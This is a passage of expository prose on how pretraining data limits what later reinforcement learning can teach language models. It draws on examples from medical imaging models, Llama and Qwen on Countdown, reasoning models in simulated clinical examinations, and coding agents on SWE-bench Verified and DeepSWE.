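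The premise fits specialised medical models better. The first Barrett's system learned to detect disease from saved images alone, and the models that predicted death from billing codes learned only from closed records. The liver detector was an exception, because it was retrained on the frames it had got wrong.

Pretraining can still affect a large model after all the later stages, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes shows. On Countdown, Llama fell well short of Qwen until researchers taught it to check its work and backtrack. Results on distillation support this, since a student's initial habits influence which teacher it can learn from. But closing the gap may take only a few examples, since a small set was enough for Llama.

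It is less clear whether practice in one field changes habits in another. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had both had extensive reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers. They still did much worse in Chiu and colleagues' simulated examinations when they had to ask for the facts, though the test itself may explain part of the gap. Mathematics problems normally include everything needed to solve them, so practising on them may do little to teach a model to ask for more information. Nobody has compared these models with versions pretrained on fuller records of clinical work.

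In the closest comparison for coding, Singhal and colleagues added agents' runs and natural software records before the later stages of training. This made little difference to the final score on SWE-bench Verified but raised the score on DeepSWE, whose tasks are longer and harder, by about a third. Later training may therefore make up for most of what earlier training lacked on familiar tasks, but less of it on long tasks.
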